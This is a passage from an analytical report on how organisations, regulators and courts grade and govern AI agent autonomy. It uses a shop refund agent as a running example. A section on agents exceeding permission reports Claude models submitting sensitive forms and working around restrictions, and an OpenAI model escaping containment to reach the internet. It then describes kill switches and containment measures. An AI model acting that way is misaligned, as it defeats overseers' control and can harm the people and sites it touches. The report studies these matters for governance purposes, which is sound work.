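The result depends on how well people supervise. If staff who check all day catch only 30% of errors, the threshold rises to 3.1% and the agent qualifies without having improved. Managers who get this result should probably try to fix the supervision before removing it.

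The shop could then write its permissions like this.

| Permission | Refunds it covers |
|---|---|
| A2: the agent recommends and staff make the payment | All refunds, while a fault in the payment tool is under investigation |
| A3 with approval of each payment | All refunds at the start, and refunds of £50 or more permanently |
| A3 without approval, after a one-hour hold | Refunds under £50, once the agent has passed a test |

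For the test, staff could work out 2,000 small refunds without seeing the agent's answers, then compare the results. If the agent got no more than 20 wrong, its measured error rate would be 1% or less. Allowing for the margin of error, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, which is just under the threshold.

After that, staff would check a random 200 small refunds every week in the same way, and would bring back approval if they found six or more errors. An agent whose true error rate was still 1% would fail this check by chance about once in 60 weeks. If its error rate had gone back up to 3%, it would fail in slightly more than half of weeks, so the shop would usually find out within two weeks. Approval would also return immediately after a change of model, tool or returns policy, and stay until the agent had passed the test again.

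Raising the permission should take a manager's signature, but any employee on duty should be able to lower it. If something has gone badly wrong, a week without approvals could do much more harm than losing some staff time to a week of unnecessary ones. ExxonMobil's procedure suits this arrangement because the company can move a system between A2 and A3 without regrading its capability. Adding a new tool is different because it may also raise the capability grade.

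### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework for AI agents sets no ceiling on autonomy and requires no particular set of levels. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026, and the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first of its kind. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, and the current text is version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

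IMDA treats risk as a combination of how likely something is to go wrong and how bad the result would be. Autonomy raises the likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. Severity depends on whether the agent's actions can be reversed, whether it can access sensitive data, and whether it can change records or only read them. An organisation weighs these factors, limits the agent's tools and freedom, and then decides whether it can accept the remaining risk.

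That leaves a lot to judgement. For example, IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. Elsewhere it describes an agent that needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The refund agent's managers could cite the first passage to justify requiring approval for every refund, and the second to justify their £50 limit.

The companies in IMDA's case studies have defined their own levels of autonomy. Dayos, an automation company, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

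| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the person who asked; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to accounting codes | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

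Grading each type of request separately, which ExxonMobil doesn't do, keeps the riskiest tenth from limiting the autonomy allowed for the other nine tenths. But Dayos classes the first group as fully reversible, which seems too generous. If the agent gives access to the wrong person, an administrator can withdraw it but can't undo what that person has already read. Because audits happen every two weeks and cover only a sample, the access might last a long time.

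MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, uses five levels of autonomy to decide how much scrutiny an agent gets before approval. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the highest may also need a review of how they fit into the company's systems. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels until the software is in place.

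An organization can also expand an agent's permission by widening where it works. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for less critical systems and with no connections to outside tools. It has since built central logging and a list of approved tools, and is now extending the coding agents to other agencies. This approach limits the damage an unexpected failure can do and gives the agency some experience to base the next decision on.

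IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which changes trigger a new review. It suggests a light review for small changes, such as refining an agent's instructions, and a full one for a new model or a change in autonomy. This distinction may be hard to apply, because rewording one sentence in the refund agent's instructions could change how it interprets the returns policy. IMDA itself warns that small modifications can cascade through a complex system. A shop could rerun the same test cases after every change and use the results to decide how much review the change needs.

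IMDA also suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, although planting errors and checking whether people catch them shows more clearly how well they supervise.

### Certificates from an outside body

At ExxonMobil and in Singapore, the organisation that wants to use an agent decides how much autonomy to give it. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates, which would cap an agent's level for a particular model, set of tools and environment. The body could be a government institute, a non-profit such as METR or a company. Each certificate would be attached to the agent as data, so that other developers and agents could read it before working with the agent.

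To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". The autonomy case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model it on the safety case, which industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to argue that a system is safe in a stated setting. The outside body would then run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the agent behaved as described in the case. Otherwise, the developer could revise the agent or the case and try again.

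It is difficult to show that an agent operates at a level no higher than the one permitted. Suppose the refund agent requested approval in all of 1,000 test runs. The true rate at which it skips approval could still be as high as 0.3%, which at the shop's volume would mean three unapproved payments a day. Testers would need tens of thousands of runs to rule that out. In this agent, however, ordinary software blocks every payment until an employee approves it, and confirming this in the code gives much better evidence than any number of test runs. If requests for approval depended on the model instead, testing would be the only source of evidence. An autonomy case should therefore state which limits are enforced in code and which depend on the model's behaviour.

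A certificate becomes invalid when the agent's specifications or surroundings change. If the shop gave the refund agent a tool for issuing vouchers, the developer would have to submit a new case, though the body could speed up the procedure for a minor change. This could be a serious burden, since developers may change an agent's tools every week. They would be tempted to put off useful changes or to describe large ones as minor. Feng and colleagues don't specify who decides which changes are minor, though a real scheme would depend heavily on that.

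A certificate also doesn't show whether a level of autonomy is wise. It could confirm that a rival's refund agent never exceeds level 4 even if the agent gets one refund in ten wrong. Feng and colleagues intend certificates to inform risk assessments, so a shop that bought a certified agent would still have to decide, as ExxonMobil does, whether it can accept that level of autonomy for its own payments.

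### Systems that drift

A permitted level of autonomy can become outdated even if no one changes the agent. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that fixed categories, including levels of autonomy, are no longer enough for such agents.

One of their reasons is that the same model may summarise articles for one user and support medical decisions for another. This is a good objection to grading models, but it largely does not apply to ExxonMobil's and IMDA's methods, which assess a particular system in a particular use. The objection about drift is harder to answer. When clinicians come to trust an advisory program so much that they rarely overrule it, the program is in effect making the decisions, but it is still officially classed as advisory and has only the safeguards set for that level.

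Engin and Hand propose tracking three things continuously: who really makes the decisions (decision authority), how far the system runs without people stepping in (process autonomy), and how responsibility is shared when something goes wrong (accountability). Their example is a system for dispatching emergency services. At first, dispatchers make the decisions and are clearly responsible for them. As the city relies on the system more, the system acts in real time, and responsibility spreads among the dispatchers, the developers and the city's managers.

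They also describe thresholds at which oversight should change. One comes when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples, as the shop's staff would once small refunds went out without approval. Another comes when a system moves from making recommendations to making decisions.

Decision authority would be the most useful of the three to track in the shop. Suppose staff rejected 3% of the agent's proposals in January and 0.5% in June, while the weekly samples showed the agent making as many mistakes as before. The agent would still be at A3 with approval, but most of the real decisions would have passed from the staff to the software.

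Engin and Hand would keep categories. They compare their approach to credit scoring, in which a lender scores each borrower on a continuous scale and moves the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes. The lender still sorts borrowers into "accept" and "reject", but does so using a measurement that it keeps up to date. Similarly, a regulator could keep fixed risk tiers as a baseline while organisations adjust their oversight within each tier.

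Lenders can check their scores against whether people repaid, but there is no agreed way to measure how much decision authority a program has. Engin and Hand acknowledge that quantifying the three dimensions is an unsolved problem. They argue from examples and don't test the approach in any organisation.

Their approach is also harder to use than a single grade. An employee can remember "ask before paying £50 or more" but would struggle to apply three readings that change every month. If managers moved the limit each time a reading changed, nobody would be sure which refunds needed approval. Engin and Hand recognise this danger and compare it to the way a statistical model can react to noise. A reasonable compromise is to give staff a few fixed permissions to follow and have managers track the measurements, changing a permission only when a measurement crosses a threshold they set beforehand.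 The shop already does this for errors, using the refund agent's weekly sample, and could do the same for the rejection rate.

### The case against full autonomy

All of these methods allow a fully autonomous agent if circumstances justify one, but Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build one.

Their scale has five steps, based on how much the model controls what a program does. On the lowest step, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. On the second, the model chooses between paths a programmer has laid out. On the third, it chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, and on the fourth, it decides whether to carry on to another action. On the fifth, a fully autonomous agent can write and run new code.

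Mitchell and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of each level of autonomy for values including privacy, accuracy and safety. They conclude that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control. Safety worries them most, because an unsafe action can kill people. They support agents that leave people in control, and call for better ways to keep that control and to verify that agents are safe. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by checking other systems.

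The example is a strong reason to forbid autonomy in nuclear weapons, where a single wrong action could be catastrophic and irreversible, but a much weaker reason to forbid an autonomous agent that sorts duplicate photographs.

Feng and colleagues offer a more general reply. They accept that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but see two possible exceptions. An agent might work in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect the outside world, or the work might be so complex that human intervention would make the result worse. The first exception is more convincing because it removes most of the possible harm. The second gives a reason to keep people out of individual steps, but doesn't show that they should be unable to stop the agent.

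Another difficulty is that a ban based on the scale's top step would catch many harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Coding agents would be on the top step because they routinely write and run new code, though often on a sealed-off machine that contains nothing of value. The refund agent would be a step lower, even if the shop let it send any sum to anyone, because it only uses tools that its developers gave it. The ban would also not account for whether a system needs approval to act, since the steps describe what the model controls within the program and an approval rule can be added at any of them.

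Critics can also question whether human control always lowers risk. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But people designed that check, decided what it should block and could switch it off. The result is therefore a good argument against relying on a person to approve every step, but it gives little support for allowing an agent that nobody can stop.

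In practice the disagreement is fairly narrow. Zheng and colleagues include full autonomy on their scale but expect to assign it rarely, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would accept it only for a system that is contained, limited and reliably aligned. Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion is well supported if read as a ban on agents that can affect the outside world and nobody can halt. For agents in closed environments, the case for a ban depends on whether the environment stays closed.

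### When an agent exceeds its permission

Recent incidents suggest that this is a real worry. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models did things on real websites that they should not have done. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form, and in others it worked around a restriction to reach data it had no permission to use. US government agencies ran some of the websites, and Anthropic notified each agency.

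Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world effects, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It gives examples but no rate, so the cases can't show how often an agent exceeds its permission. They do show that setting a permitted level of autonomy doesn't ensure that an agent stays within it. An instruction to stay within limits is one more input to the model, which may fail to follow it or find a route that its developers didn't think to forbid.

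*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. A test on a copy of the web is less realistic, but a model with no connection can't submit a form to a real website, however it interprets its instructions. IMDA also prefers access controls that block a tool to instructions not to use it. For the refund agent, this means putting the £50 limit in the payment system, because a persuasive customer might talk the agent out of a limit that is only in its instructions.

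OpenAI's containment failed in September 2026, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for three stages: research, internal use and public release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company has its strongest models continually test the containment. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

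Like ExxonMobil's procedure, the stage reviews separate what a system can do from what it is permitted to do, so a highly capable model may still be allowed to work only inside a sealed research system. The reviews also require somebody to look at the evidence again at a fixed point, which a permitted level does not.

For emergencies, OpenAI has built a central system that can stop any model running on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself breaks down. The second feature may matter more than the speed, because when a stop button fails unnoticed, people wrongly believe they still have control. The shop could copy this feature by having the payment system refuse all payments whenever it loses contact with the software that records approvals.

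The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. Faster detection would help this shop far more than a faster stop. If the refund agent handled its 1,000 requests over ten hours, it would finish one about every 36 seconds, so a 35-second halt would let through about one more payment. But if the shop discovered a fault only through its weekly sample, up to 5,600 small refunds might already have gone out.

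OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The paper's guidelines also cover how to investigate a model that has acted against its developers' intentions. A company that follows them has to decide whether the evidence behind its last permission still holds before letting the model continue.

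## How law and regulators use levels of autonomy

A company can change its agent's permitted level of autonomy with a manager's approval, but it can't change the legal duties that come with using the agent. Few of those duties are based on numbered levels. The EU's AI Act mentions levels of autonomy but doesn't list any. British law on self-driving vehicles and US policy on autonomous weapons each depend mainly on a single distinction. Europe's aviation safety agency, however, uses graded levels to decide how much evidence developers must provide.

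### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers only what it defines as an "AI system". Under Article 3, this is a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act doesn't number the levels or describe any of them.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain levels of autonomy in terms of human involvement. At one extreme, people operate every function by hand, and at the other, the system works with no human involvement. Only systems at the first extreme fall outside the definition of an AI system. A program qualifies even if a person must type in its inputs, provided it generates an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly.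 A program that only makes recommendations can also qualify.

The definition therefore requires autonomy, but this requirement is easy to meet. All five versions of the refund agent that its developers could build would meet it, from the one that acts only on an employee's instructions to the one that pays every refund alone. The inference requirement excludes more software, because the Act leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people. Learning during use is optional, so the agent isn't exempt just because its model doesn't change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

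Autonomy matters again for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain uses in areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring, as well as some AI in regulated products. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

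- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

A provider can't look up what oversight is "commensurate" with a particular level of autonomy. If a hiring agent rejects applicants on its own, for example, Article 14 doesn't settle whether a person must approve each rejection, check a sample or just have a stop button. One firmer rule covers remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

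Leaving out a scale makes providers consider autonomy together with risk and context, which is an advantage. But two careful providers can reach different answers and not know who is right until a regulator or court decides.

It is also unclear how to check whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but not that anyone would press it in time. Anthropic's testers refused so few dangerous commands that an approval step alone looks like poor evidence of effective oversight.

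These duties haven't started yet. An amending regulation moved the start date for the high-risk uses that the Act lists from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU's reasons included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date will mostly be exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Removing an approval step from a hiring agent should count as a significant change because it alters how much oversight the agent needs, but the amendment leaves this unclear.

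The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because paying shop refunds isn't one of the listed uses. If the shop used a similar agent to screen job applications, Article 14 would probably apply, even if that agent had less autonomy.

### A single threshold for self-driving vehicles

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle either passes or fails the "self-driving test". To pass, it must have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

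The government must publish safety principles for judging vehicles. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, these principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

The monitoring condition rules out SAE level 2, however well the car steers, but not level 3. The Act distinguishes features that need a "user-in-charge" (someone in the vehicle who could take control) from features that don't.

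According to an official explanatory note, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), a vehicle must pass the test and meet other requirements before legal responsibility for its behaviour can change. Once the government has authorised a vehicle and its self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. If it runs a red light, the company that obtained the authorisation is responsible. The user-in-charge can lose this protection if the vehicle asks them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed.

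This arrangement is clearer for drivers than a gradual shift of responsibility, because they only need to know whether an authorised feature is on, not how autonomous it is. The regulator also makes its decision before the car is on the road, so a court doesn't have to assess how autonomous the car was after a crash. But much depends on the handover, when responsibility returns to someone who may have been reading a minute earlier.

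The government can't authorise any vehicle until the safety principles take effect, so British courts have no experience yet of how well the transfer of responsibility works. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to implement the Act in 2027, but some parts start earlier. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* reports that the rules on permits for automated passenger services started on 15 May 2026. Restrictions on marketing terms for automated vehicles start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

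### Aviation: more evidence for higher levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out three levels of AI, each with two parts, in its 2024 guidance on machine learning.

| Level | What the AI does | Authority left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person to decide | Full |
| 2A | Carries out actions under a person's direction | Full |
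| 2B | Decides and acts under a person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, alerting a person when needed | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The order of the levels resembles Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, from help in gathering information at the bottom to independent action at the top. A tool that highlights nearby aircraft for an air traffic controller would be at 1A. A system that shares a flying task with the pilot and can make some decisions itself would be at 2B.

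The level partly determines what evidence a developer must give EASA. Even at level 1, EASA asks for evidence about matters such as the training data and the model's performance. At level 2, it also asks for evidence about how the person and the system work together, including whether each can follow what the other is doing. The amount of evidence also depends on how critical the function is to safety, so a system at a low level can still need a lot of it.

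EASA uses its levels to decide what evidence a system needs for approval, which makes grading errors easier to correct. If an assessor puts a system one level too low, the agency can ask for the missing evidence before approving it. A similar error in a liability case could make the wrong company pay. The main gap in the 2024 guidance is that it covers only levels 1 and 2, so it doesn't specify what evidence would justify removing the pilot's authority, which is the hardest case.

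The AI Act affects aviation indirectly. Under the 2026 amendments, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components.

### Who selects the target

The January 2023 edition of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by whether an operator selects their targets. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected.

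A missile that steers itself to a ship its operators chose is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A defensive gun that picks out incoming missiles and fires at them is autonomous, even if a sailor is watching and can stop it. On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous falls roughly between level 5, where the system acts only if a human approves, and level 6, where it acts unless a human vetoes.

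The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised autonomous weapons, such as those that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. Designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those levels can differ from one weapon to another, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

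Choosing whom or what to attack is a sensible place to draw the line because that decision has the gravest consequences. But the line depends on who formally makes the decision. If software proposes a target every 45 seconds and an officer approves nearly all of them, the officer has still formally selected each target. The weapon therefore remains semi-autonomous and avoids the special review, even though the software in effect chooses most of the targets.

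### Moving liability with the level

None of these rules determines who pays when a business's agent makes an ordinary mistake. Tort law often does, since it lets an injured party claim compensation without having a contract with whoever caused the harm. Many tort claims concern negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Soder, Smakman, Dunlop and Sussman, proposes using five levels of autonomy to help courts divide liability between users and developers. An agent's level depends on how broad its functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools and environments it can access.

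A user who chooses the task, sets the method and checks each step has many chances to prevent a mistake. The user has fewer chances when the agent makes more of these decisions, while the developer still decides which safeguards to build in. On this reasoning, the developer should bear more of the liability as the agent becomes more autonomous.

At levels 1 and 2, where agents do narrow tasks under close oversight, liability stays largely with the user. At level 5, where agents act with minimal human intervention, developers bear more of it. Level 5 agents might justify strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Whether level 4 agents justify it would depend on built-in checks, such as requiring a person to approve transactions.

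The brief takes its model from British vehicle law, including a 2018 Act under which an insurer compensates the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. But Interface overstates the resemblance by describing the British approach as relying on levels of autonomy. The 2024 Act has one main threshold, and a regulator applies it in advance. Nobody authorises AI agents in this way, as Interface acknowledges, so a court would have to work out an agent's level after the harm occurred.

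Suppose an outside supplier built the shop's refund agent using another company's model, and the managers now let it pay refunds under £50 without approval. The agent mistakenly proposes a £380 refund for a £38 order, and an employee approves it. It also pays £45 on its own for a product that the returns policy doesn't cover. The shop can't get either sum back and wants the supplier to pay.

The £380 payment looks like a level 1 or 2 case, in which the shop would bear the loss, because the agent was doing a narrow job and an employee checked the result. But Interface also uses approving financial transactions as an example of a control point in level 3 or 4 agents, and at those levels responsibility may already be moving to the supplier.

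Responsibility for the £45 payment is also hard to assign. The agent acted without asking, but only on one kind of task and below a limit set by the shop, which might put it at level 3. In the brief's summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at level 3, but the main text groups level 3 with the levels at which users are more clearly in charge. A court could therefore use the proposal to support either side.

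Tort law may not suit this dispute, because English courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a shop and its supplier would normally rely on their contract. A customer wrongly refused a refund would usually have a claim against the shop, whatever the agent's level of autonomy.

### Several firms, one approver

Interface's two categories, user and developer, simplify a longer chain of companies. The model company influences how well the agent understands a message, and the supplier designs the approval screen. The payment company may set spending limits, and the shop writes the returns policy. If that policy was ambiguous, the shop might be largely to blame for the £45 payment, even though its staff never saw the payment.

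Interface recognises this as the "many hands" problem. It suggests that an effective system will often hold everyone on the developer's side jointly responsible, so that an injured person doesn't have to find out which company made the mistake. This would help someone with little money or technical knowledge. But it weakens the argument from control, because the model company could have to pay for a badly designed approval screen it had never seen.

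Pan, Swaroop and colleagues ask in *AI Agents & Liability* who is best able to prevent a harm. That question works better when a court considers each company separately. For the £380 payment, the supplier could have made the system reject any refund larger than the original price. The fact that this safeguard would have been cheap matters more to the case than whether the agent was at level 2 or 3.

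The employee's position raises a different problem, the "moral crumple zone". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined this term for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

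The employee who approved £380 could easily end up in this position. The record shows the employee's name and click, but it may not show that they had hundreds more requests to check or that the screen left out the original price. If a rule treated every approval as human control, the shop would remain liable and might discipline the employee, while the supplier would escape responsibility for the screen.

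Britain's vehicle law guards against this by protecting the user-in-charge while an authorised feature is driving. For high-risk systems, Article 26(2) of the AI Act instead requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. An employee with the authority to refuse a payment but only five seconds to read it would still be a weak safeguard, so a court should also consider the employee's workload.

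Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level is a design choice. If so, companies have a reason to choose a level that limits their liability. Interface sees a benefit in this, because developers might prefer level 3 or 4 designs with useful controls if level 5 agents carried more liability.

They might also add controls that do very little. On the earlier figures, the agent's errors in small refunds would cost £480 a day if nobody checked them. Suppose a court made the supplier pay for all errors if the agent worked alone and none if staff approved each payment. Adding an approval button would then save the supplier £480 a day, however many errors staff caught. The remaining losses would be £192 a day if staff caught 60% of the errors, and £456 if they were tired and caught 5%.

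The shop could respond by negotiating a lower price or a guarantee, although Interface warns that companies further down the chain often have less bargaining power. A better rule would credit the supplier only for control that works. The shop and the supplier could plant errors and measure how many the approval step catches, and a court could treat a very low rate as evidence that the step was nominal.

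If developers carried too much of the liability, a shop might buy the most autonomous agent available and stop supervising it, expecting the developer to pay for any mistakes. Interface therefore wants users to keep a duty to choose agents carefully and oversee them where they can.

### Liability based on the interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes, mainly for US tort law, that a court could instead examine what happened between the user and the agent before the harm. The paper distinguishes three kinds of interaction: a person using AI as a simple tool, a person and an AI planning a task together, and an AI drifting from what anyone asked it to do. One incident can include more than one kind, so the court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole system.

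Among Yao's cases, the one most like a wrong refund involves Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman couldn't pay that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. This account comes from a newspaper report, not a court's findings. In Yao's analysis, Heyneman had authorised the agent to seek access to Davos, but not in such an expensive way.

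Yao gives four questions that courts could answer from a log of instructions, tool calls and approvals. The answers for the shop's two mistakes might be as follows.

| Question | £380, approved | £45, paid unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person set the overall goal? | Yes, to handle refunds | Yes, to handle refunds |
| Do the logged steps connect that goal to the payment? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the step within the agent's scope and permissions? | Yes, once the employee approved it | Yes, under the £50 limit |
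| Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | No | Arguably, because the money is hard to recover |

Both payments served the shop's goal, so neither was drift. Yao compares this kind of work to hiring an independent contractor, where the client sets the goal and the contractor chooses the method. The client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. For an agent, Yao would often place that liability on the developer or deployer that failed to limit what the agent could do.

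This suggests the supplier is to blame for the £45 payment, but the managers also chose to let the agent make small payments without asking. Yao accepts that such an informed and specific choice can increase the user's share of the blame. Since the limit was low and the managers understood it, the shop would probably bear much of the loss.

The most useful evidence about the £380 payment would be what the approval screen showed. Yao compares a person who acts on an AI's recommendation to a professional who relies on a consultant. The professional should question advice that is obviously wrong, but the consultant must not hide the information needed to question it. If the screen showed £380 beside an original price of £38, the shop's side was careless. If it showed only the agent's confidently worded summary, more of the fault would lie with the supplier. This approach deals with the moral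 crumple zone better than a level of autonomy does, because the court has to consider what the employee could have known.

If the agent instead drifted and began sending the shop's money to a charity nobody had mentioned, no logged steps would connect the payments to the goal of handling refunds. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", a departure from the job so large that the employer is no longer liable. The user would not be liable, and the developer would face strict product liability for a defective design.

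One weakness of the contractor comparison is that a human contractor can be sued and may have insurance, while the agent has no money and isn't a legal person. The traditional rule explains why the client might not have to pay, but not why the developer should pay instead. Yao argues separately that the developer should pay because it chose to give the agent broad powers without adequate limits.

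The approach also depends on good logs, which the company facing the claim may control. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective records as evidence against that company. This would give companies a reason to keep records, but even a complete log may not show whether an employee read the screen. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests, and that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions.

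Neither proposal lets a company escape responsibility just because its agent acted alone. The California law AB 316, which Yao cites, already bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence.

A court would have to establish different facts about the shop's losses under each approach.

| Approach | What a court would have to find |
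|---|---|
| Duty of oversight, as in the AI Act, if it covered refunds | Whether people could oversee the agent effectively, given its risks, autonomy and use |
| Single threshold, as in British vehicle law | Whether a regulator had authorised the agent to pay unmonitored, and whether that mode was on |
| Liability by level | The agent's level, and what care the shop and the supplier should have taken at that level |
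| Liability by interaction | Where the payment departed from what the shop had authorised, and who should have prevented it |
| Strict product liability | Whether the agent was defective, and whether the defect caused the loss |

EASA's levels and Directive 3000.09 aren't in the table because they mainly guide officials who review a system before use.

The interaction approach fits the refund cases best, because it uses facts about the particular payment and doesn't require a court to decide the agent's level of autonomy first. But it would be expensive, and no shop would pay lawyers and technical experts to study a log over a £45 loss. For losses of that size, the shop and the supplier would do better to agree in their contract who pays. For example, the supplier could pay when the agent exceeds a limit that its software should have enforced, and the shop could pay for mistakes within the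 limits that its managers chose.
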